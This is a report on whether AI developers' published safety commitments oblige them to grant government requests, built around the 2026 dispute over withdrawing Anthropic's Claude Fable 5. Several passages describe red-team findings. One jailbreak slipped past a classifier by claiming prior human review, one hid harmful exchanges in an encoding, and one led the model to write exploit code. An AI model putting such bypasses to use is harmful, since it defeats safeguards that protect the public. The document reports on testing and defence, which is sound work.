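# How far AI developers' published safety commitments bind them when governments make specific requests

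## What do AI developers promise, and what do governments ask of them?

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google, Meta and xAI have models of their own. Since 2023 these companies have published policies on how they will limit the harm their models could do, and have signed joint pledges with governments. A safety commitment is a developer's published statement of what it will or will not do to limit harm from its AI models.

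Governments sometimes ask an AI company for something specific, such as fixing a flaw, withdrawing a model, letting officials test it before release, or dropping a restriction on its use. In June 2026 the White House asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw its model Claude Fable 5. The Pentagon has quarrelled with Anthropic over limits on how its models are used, and in September 2026 developers withheld new models from Britain's testing institute. Whether the companies' earlier commitments obliged them to agree depends a good deal on the commitment and the kind of request.

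### From a general stress on safety to a rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, meaning a published policy that links measured model capabilities to required safeguards. It is a useful example because its first three pages contain three different kinds of statement.

On the first page OpenAI writes, "We build for safety at every step". This is safety emphasis, which means publicly stressing safety in general without naming a particular act. It would be hard to show that OpenAI had failed to do this on any given day, and harder to tell from the statement whether the company should withdraw a given model. Statements that mention governments can be just as general. In a 2026 post about its Astra model, OpenAI said it was committed to working with governments and safety institutes so that such models are released responsibly. An official who wants access to Astra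 could quote this commitment, but it doesn't specify what access OpenAI would give, to whom, or when.

Two pages into the framework, OpenAI reports that before release it puts models "through frontier capability evaluations to measure the full extent of model capabilities". This is a statement of present fact, which someone with the company's records could check. Strictly, it is not a promise, though readers tend to take such sentences as promises. If OpenAI stopped testing next month, the sentence would still have been true when OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes and monitoring in the same way.

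OpenAI says it does not "deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" it has sufficiently minimized the risks. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. At the higher Critical threshold, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

A rule like this is much more specific, since it names a trigger and an act. The trigger has also been met. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But OpenAI keeps discretion over how the rule applies and what it says. Its own leadership decides whether the risks are "sufficiently minimized", with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee. The company can also change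 the text. Two weeks before the Astra announcement, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were nearing or reaching the critical thresholds.

In the first version of its framework, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy also provides for a published roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic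 calls "not hard commitments". Some firm conditional rules remain. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, the company will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to a statement in its safety policy has to check which part and which version of the policy it comes from. The changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Governments have no say in changes to the policy, which the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose and the board approves after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

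### Joint pledges

In a joint pledge, unlike in a framework, companies make their promises to a government and alongside their rivals. These promises are often no more exact than those in a framework.

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced the first large set of voluntary commitments, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

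The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. The companies commit to:

- red-team their models, which means having people attack them in order to find failures, with both staff and outsiders taking part;
- work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
- guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
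- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are suited for;
- prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Items that concern particular models cover only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else on the market in mid-2023. Today's frontier models easily meet that condition. The companies intended the pledge to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so a change of president did not end it. But none of the eight items gives officials a right to demand that a company fix a named flaw or withdraw a named model. The text also has no provision for investigating or penalizing a breach. The White House called the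 commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

The British and South Korean governments announced the second pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations initially agreed to it, a more international group than for the first pledge. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The British government had added more names by February 2025, according to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

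Many safety frameworks exist because of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Each company that signed promises to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. In the framework, the company must set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep its models below them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

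Under the Seoul text, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by their home governments. They should share with those governments, again as appropriate, details too sensitive to publish. They must also explain how governments and others take part in assessing their models, "if at all". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. Britain co-hosted the summit, but its testing institute can rely only on the looser mentions of independent evaluators, trusted actors and other bodies that a home government deems appropriate. Like the White House text, the Seoul text has no enforcement clause. Outside researchers have since scored companies on how well they keep such pledges, but a low score carries no penalty.

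The newest pledge dates from September 29, 2026. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), it is called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for internal controls on models, outside audits and a board-level committee to review progress. President Trump described it as "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

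*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) describes a December meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force that set deadlines, which the accord had lacked. By December 31 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for completing any of their work.

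### Signed agreements, and the testing they cover

Some developers have also made individual agreements with two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. By November 2026, CAISI apparently had a longer name, abbreviated CAISSI. PBS News uses that acronym in *AP sources* (2026), which reports that the center's staff had been asked to answer informally to the White House.

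Much of their work concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, for instance by putting a forbidden request into a cipher. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. One common defence is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever looks harmful. In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its release.

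Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such testing in some detail. Under agreements with the company, both bodies tested its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Testers found that a request could get past the classifier if it came with a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic patched this flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in an encoding. Anthropic restructured its defences in response, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. A government that asks a company to "fix" a jailbreak could therefore be asking for a small patch or for a major restructuring of its safeguards.

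"Access" is just as broad a term. Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models with no safeguards, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' live scores, none of which come with an ordinary customer account.

These agreements are the most specific kind of statement, because they concern a named tester and actual systems. Both sides still call the work voluntary. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers to "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither announcement gives the terms on which a company may stop, so an agreement is weak evidence that a developer is obliged to give testers access to its next model.

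### Five kinds of demand

Government demands also run from loose to exact, though what mostly changes along the way is their legal force.

An informal request is a call, message or meeting in which an official asks for something. The company can legally decline, and outsiders often cannot learn exactly what the official asked for. The December deadlines show that such a meeting can also end in a new commitment. A public letter has no more legal force than a phone call, but anyone can read it and notice a refusal. Both are specific requests, meaning demands for one identified act by one or more developers, without the force of law.

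A contract term binds a company that signs it. As a customer, the government can make the term a condition of buying. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is largely over terms of this kind.

A directive is an instruction that a government presents as legally binding. Whether it is binding depends on the statute behind it, and a company that doubts it is can go to court. A statutory duty comes from the legislature and applies to every company the statute covers, whatever that company has promised. For example, California's SB 53 imposes such duties on frontier AI developers.

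Outsiders can't always easily tell which of these a government is using. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders would find it hard to classify a request made under that framework, let alone judge it.

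### Bound in what sense?

People who argue that a company "has to" agree may mean that it is morally bound, because it gave its word and others relied on it. They may mean that it is legally bound, so a court or regulator could order it to act or penalize it. Or they may mean only that it will lose something by refusing, such as a contract, customers or the goodwill of officials.

A company's moral obligations, its legal obligations and the consequences it faces can easily differ. If a Seoul signatory releases a model that it has found to exceed its own threshold, it has broken its word but may not have broken any law, and it may face no consequences if nobody notices. A company that refuses to give officials early access it never promised has broken no promise and perhaps no law, but it could still lose a government contract over the refusal. When Trump used the phrase "morally binding",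 he answered the moral question but not the legal one.

Some of the cooperation that looks like duty is probably self-interest. In September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with American and British testers, although no rules required them to. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, interpreted this as part of an effort to avoid stricter rules. If he is right, a company might agree to a request it has no duty to grant, and might stop agreeing once the threat of regulation fades.

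The table pairs each kind of developer statement with each kind of government demand. Each cell shows roughly what the statement adds to the demand.

| Statement | Informal request or public letter | Contract term | Directive or statutory duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety emphasis | Little: it names no act | Nothing, unless the contract makes it specific | Little: the duty comes from the law |
| Present fact | A claim that officials can ask the company to prove | A fact the buyer can ask the company to guarantee | Possible liability if the claim is false |
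| Conditional rule | A strong argument, if the trigger has occurred and the rule names the act | Ready-made wording for a term | A duty to follow the rule, where a law says so |
| Joint pledge | An argument, if the pledge covers the act | A starting point for negotiation | A stopgap until law arrives |
| Signed agreement | The best argument, within the agreement's terms | Possibly a contract already | Detail on how to comply, where the law allows it |

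## What happened when the White House asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5?

On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, 2026, senior officials phoned Anthropic with an informal request about a flaw in Claude Fable 5, which the company had released three days earlier. A directive from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. Letters and public statements establish most of the dates, but almost everything published about the phone calls comes from anonymous sources, who contradict one another.

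### A restricted model and a public version

In early April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company said the model could cause serious harm if misused, and gave it only to selected organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this restricted release, called Project Glasswing, began with 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft. The firms were meant to find and patch flaws in their own software before hackers found them. Anthropic then added about 40 more US software companies in consultation with security agencies.

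The release improved relations with the White House for a while. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) describes an April meeting between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Both sides tried to keep the meeting separate from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic lost some of that trust when it next expanded Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on The Washington Post, report that the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecoms company, and a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly did so.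 Anthropic had therefore granted at least one specific request weeks before the Fable dispute, but the two sides disagree about whether it did so under threat. The White House told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that it had threatened export controls over the matter. A source close to Anthropic said that the company acted without any such threat. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

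On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers can offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The order states that it does not create any mandatory licensing requirement. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that its next release would be the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

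Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together a week later, on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers and other protections meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had all tried to break those protections before launch. Anthropic also says it made clear at launch that some jailbreaks would probably get through.

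### Amazon's report

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 after its launch and found a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards and led it to point out several security flaws in software and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government.

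Sources differ on how the report reached the White House. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company notified Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the flaw on Thursday, June 11, during a pre-scheduled call with officials about another matter. They sent him to Bessent, and the two spoke that day. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said instead that Amazon was responding to an administration request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that Thursday evening and the next morning.

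The White House asked the NSA to help review the findings. The agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, according to sources cited in WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

### The calls on June 12

On Friday morning Bessent, Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to decide what to do. Amodei then joined three calls with a changing group of about half a dozen senior officials, Politico reported, citing administration sources. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the same risk as a broader jailbreak.

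Nearly everyone who described the calls to reporters did so anonymously. The main named source on the administration's side is David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, who posted his account on X on June 13, 2026. Sacks introduced it as what he believed to be true after "a number of conversations with folks inside and outside government", so it is partly second-hand.

| Point in dispute | Administration officials, mostly anonymous | People close to Anthropic, anonymous | On the record |
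|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, one told Axios. Others told Politico that Amodei was at first unavailable, at a wellness retreat. | Officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes, a person told Politico. | An Anthropic spokesperson called the retreat story "absolutely false". |
| The demand | Officials urged Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily and work with them on the flaw. One spoke of "begging them for hours". | There was no begging or asking, "just a declared 90 minute deadline" to take the models down. | Sacks wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. |
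| Details of the threat | Officials felt that they had "proof" after the NSA saw Amazon's findings. | The first call mentioned a "national security threat" and gave no details, a source told Axios. | Anthropic wrote that night that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. |
| The reply | Anthropic's opening position was that "this is not a real issue", a source told Axios. | Anthropic never refused to fix anything, a source told Fox Business. | Sacks wrote, "Dario refused." |
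| Notice of the release | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable 5 anyway, an official told Axios. | Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object, a source told Axios. | Anthropic wrote that the US government had helped test the safeguards before launch. |

Some of the differences between these accounts can be reconciled. If the first call came at about 1 p.m., as Axios' Anthropic source said, more than four hours passed before the directive arrived, which was enough time for a 90-minute ultimatum and hours of argument after it. Politico's administration sources also said that Amodei asked for more time and information without committing to pull the model. Someone who wanted the model down that afternoon could well have taken this as a refusal, even though someone at Anthropic could honestly say that the company had refused nothing.

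The order of events is less clear. According to Politico, the controls came after Amodei had made his case and failed to persuade the officials. Axios' Anthropic source said that the company made its case after officials had told it that export controls were coming. If so, Amodei was by then responding more to a threat than to a request. A US official's later account, in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), fits either version. According to that official, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Amodei on Trump's instructions, told him that the issue needed to be resolved fast, and warned him that a letter was coming.

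The Anthropic side also made two different claims about the release. One was that the government "did not object." A person close to the company went further, telling Freifeld of Reuters that Anthropic had received the government's approval to deploy Fable 5.

### The directive and the shutdown

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter to Amodei on June 16, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence to export a particular item.

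According to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access to it, wherever that person was. Freifeld, who reported from a copy, wrote that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. Lutnick also warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

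After a day of calls about fixing or withdrawing the model, the government imposed a licensing requirement that in practice amounted to a withdrawal. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

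According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and was not required to.

### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's answer

Sacks's June 13 post is the fullest public statement of the complaint that Anthropic had gone back on its own principles. Sacks described Fable as "Mythos with guardrails" and reasoned that if the guardrails fail, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities get them. He said Anthropic had widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon, asked the government to regulate it as one, and championed the guardrails on Fable. He concluded that Anthropic was responsible for patching any vulnerability in those guardrails, "big or small".

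Sacks accused Anthropic of inconsistency on two counts. First, he said the company had always maintained that safety must come first, but here it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". His second charge concerned its lobbying over Mythos. He found it hard to understand how a company could describe a jailbreak that made a cyberweapon usable as anything less than serious. He called the administration's demand "a reasonable safety request" and said officials had imposed the controls reluctantly. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute and hoped Fable would return to general release once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

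Sacks relied on Anthropic's brand, its emphasis on safety and its past advocacy. He did not cite a clause in the company's safety framework or in any pledge.

Anthropic's main public response was its June 12 statement, which came out the evening before Sacks posted and so does not answer his points one by one. Anthropic said it was complying with the directive but disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak should be cause for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them too. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

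Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the directive did not meet those principles. This partly answers the charge about lobbying, since Anthropic was saying that it had asked for a process rather than for whatever officials might decide. The statement did not mention the phone calls or the claim that Amodei had refused.

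The same weekend, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who alleged that officials had acted partly on suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak or the controls.

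### Eighteen days of negotiation

Over the weekend, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and its policy head, Sarah Heck, spent hours on calls with Lutnick and Cairncross. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On Monday, June 15, Anthropic's security researchers met staff from CAISI and Cairncross's office in Washington and presented the company's safeguards. Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026) quotes a senior White House official as saying that a quick resolution was "up to Anthropic."

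The talks ended that day with the controls in place. A person briefed on the meetings told WIRED that Anthropic still maintained that the concerns were overblown. The same person said Commerce was willing to bring Fable 5 back, but probably only if Anthropic fully resolved the jailbreak concerns. Anthropic's public tone had softened by then. AFP's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration* (2026) quotes its spokesperson on a "shared goal of protecting US critical infrastructure".

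On June 18, a bipartisan group of House members also wrote to the government to ask why it had imposed the restrictions and whether rival companies should expect the same, according to Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (2026). The next day, Trump told an interviewer that he did not see Anthropic as a national security threat. He said that it had "behaved very responsibly" and that Amodei "responded to us very quickly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). His comments are hard to reconcile with the anonymous complaints that the company was dismissive, unless he meant only how fast Anthropic obeyed the order.

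The two sides give different accounts of the technical work that followed. The US official cited by Axios said Anthropic came to Washington wanting to prove it had already resolved everything, but CAISI and the NSA told it the changes were not good enough and prompted further fixes. Anthropic maintained that the reported bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, but said it had moved quickly to block the bypass with a new classifier. It also said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

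Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed under the controls. In a letter dated June 26, Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for Anthropic's own foreign staff, and for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

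On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. He wrote on X that day that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The June 2 order, however, had not called for such approval. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1, while the wider group of Glasswing partners was still waiting for Mythos 5. By September, Lutnick was describing the company as "back on the right side" in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

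### What Anthropic agreed to

The June 30 letter made the withdrawal conditional. Frenkel and Swanson, who viewed it for The New York Times, reported three steps that Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to take:

- proactively detect and address security risks in the models;
- work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models;
- inform the government of malicious activity.

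Four days earlier, in his June 26 letter, Lutnick had recorded a narrower commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the models under control. The later version also covers models that Anthropic has not built yet.

The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The firm adds that the specific terms remain undisclosed, and that the letter does not define criteria for reimposing the controls or guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal.

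Anthropic published its own, longer list the same day in *Redeploying Fable 5*. It said its four commitments to the government combined new proposals with nearly two years of existing collaboration, but it did not say which parts were new. The wording and dates give a rough indication.

| Published commitment | Already in place | New or expanded |
|---|---|---|
| Give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | Pre-deployment testing, including CAISI's tests of Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 | "Expanded" access, with Anthropic staff assigned to work alongside the evaluators |
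| Tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share the new safeguards for testing | Unclear; CAISI had reported flaws to Anthropic and seen the fixes | A place in a vulnerability clearinghouse that the June 2 order set up; threat reports before publication, which may be older |
| Put resources into joint security research | Some joint research | Dedicated teams and a significant allocation of computing power |
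| Work toward a shared, voluntary standard for frontier developers | Unclear | Evaluations and tools that the government can apply to other companies |

Three further measures, aimed at jailbreaks in general, were clearly new. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google had begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic was also creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and launching a programme for outside researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

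Anthropic also said it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as the severity was confirmed. This is the closest thing to a promise to fix a flaw on demand in what Anthropic published that day, but it covers only the worst cases, and Anthropic did not say who would confirm the severity. Anthropic did not promise in the post to withdraw a model at officials' request.

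## Does a public emphasis on safety create a duty to grant a particular request?

David Sacks thought Anthropic should have agreed when officials asked it to fix or withdraw Fable 5, largely because the company had always stressed safety. He was surprised that it had not, according to ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a news agency report on his post.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, but it needs to explain why a general statement would require a company to take a specific action on a particular afternoon. A company's past statement could be a promise it has to keep, an admission about how dangerous its product is, or a standard by which it has invited people to judge it. Sacks's post mixes all three, although they support different conclusions.

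### Safety emphasis as a promise

If the argument rests on a promise, it needs two premises. The first is that Anthropic, by stressing safety in public, promised to put safety ahead of its other aims. The second is that keeping this promise on June 12 required fixing Fable 5 or taking it down when officials asked. If both premises are true, Anthropic had a duty to the government to do one or the other, unless it had a good excuse.

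Philosophers disagree about why promises create obligations. T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, starts from a duty not to manipulate people unfairly. Someone who makes a promise leads another person to count on an act, and failing to do it is then much like deceiving them. He set out the conditions in his Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes in full. Call the speaker A, the listener B and the promised act X. A must do X if:

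1. A freely and deliberately makes B expect X, unless B agrees to do without it;
2. A knows that B wants this assurance;
3. A aims to give that assurance and has good reason to think it has done so;
4. B knows that A has these intentions and beliefs;
5. A intends B to know this, and knows that B does;
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and intention.

Even then, B can release A from the promise, and a "special justification" can excuse A from keeping it. The last three conditions rule out promises made by accident or through a misunderstanding.

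The table shows whether two statements meet these conditions. The first is a developer's general emphasis on safety. The second is Anthropic's much more specific commitment, in its June 30 post, to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government.

| Condition | General safety emphasis | June 30 undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| A leads B to expect X | People expect care, but the company has named no act and no particular B | Officials expect an investigation and a notice |
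| A knows B wants assurance | Probably, since customers and officials both want safe models | Yes, since it followed weeks of negotiation |
| A aims to assure B of X | Perhaps of care in general, but hardly of withdrawal on request | Apparently |
| Each side knows where the other stands (conditions 4 to 6) | Doubtful, since the two sides understood the words differently | Largely, since Anthropic published it and Commerce recorded similar terms |

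The biggest difficulty is saying what Anthropic promised. An official could argue that it promised to put safety ahead of revenue, and it may well have. But no one could tell whether that promise required a withdrawal on June 12 without first settling how dangerous the bypass was, which the two sides disagreed about.

B is also hard to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people owe promissory obligations only to those they have made promises to, whereas they owe everyone the duty not to harm. Anthropic talks about safety to customers, staff, investors, legislators and the public all at once. The government has a better claim than most of them to be B, because it helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

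Whether officials relied on Anthropic's words matters more on some theories than on others. For Scanlon, it is enough that the listener reasonably came to believe the promise. Judith Jarvis Thomson treated a promise as an invitation to rely on the speaker, which means planning around the promised act. On views like hers, a broken promise wrongs only someone who loses by it. The administration could try to meet this test. If the government did not object to the release, as people close to Anthropic say, perhaps officials held back because they trusted the company to respond well to problems. That would show they relied on Anthropic to be careful, but not that they relied on it to obey.

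Theories that don't depend on expectations are no more helpful to Sacks. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a promise gives the listener a "temporary authority or sovereignty in relation to some specific matter". Officials needed that kind of authority over whether Fable 5 stayed online, and a general emphasis on safety doesn't give it to them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) did call for a government power to block unsafe deployments, but one created by statute. Calling for such a law does not commit a company to comply with requests made without one.

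Anthropic's launch announcement further narrows any promise. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the post announcing both models, Anthropic wrote that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale. No reader could reasonably have taken this as a promise that the model would have no jailbreaks, or that Anthropic would withdraw it over the first one.

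The same post also contains the closest thing to a relevant promise. In April, Anthropic had said it hoped to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone eventually, so long as it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". On June 9 it repeated that condition and said its safeguards were robust enough. An official could fairly read this as a commitment to offer such a model only with those safeguards, and the commitment would presumably continue after launch. If Amazon's bypass showed that the safeguards did not reliably prevent misuse, then Anthropic's own condition counted in favour of withdrawal. But the condition is about misuse, and reliable safeguards need not prevent every case of it, so the answer still depends on how much harm the bypass allowed.

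### When public statements did bind the speaker

In a well-known international law case, public statements created an obligation even though nobody had accepted them as a promise. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the proceedings.

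In June 1974, while the cases were pending, the French president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground tests after that summer's series. France told New Zealand in a note that the summer's atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last. The president told a press conference in July that he had made it clear this round would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had left out the note's qualifier, he agreed that he had.

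In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice ruled that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. A state must do what it publicly declares it will do if it intends the declaration to be binding. Other states need not give anything in return, accept the declaration or even reply. Australia had not accepted France's statements. Its attorney-general told the Senate that September that the French foreign minister's words fell far short of an undertaking. The International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, restated the rule in its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006).

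The ruling does not apply well to companies, although it might seem to settle to whom the duty is owed, since Anthropic also addresses the whole world.

France had named the act it would stop and when it would stop. The court looked to the words and circumstances for an intention to be bound, and it said that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively. Interpreted that way, a general emphasis on safety commits a developer to little. The court also found that France had not kept "an arbitrary power of reconsideration", whereas developers openly reserve the right to change course and publish revised frameworks every few months.

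The ruling also rests on a need for trust between states, which have no legislature above them. A government that wants a firm commitment from a company can sign a contract or pass a law, so it has less need to treat the company's public statements as binding. National courts have their own doctrines for vague boasts and for promises that others have relied on, which differ from the *Nuclear Tests* rule.

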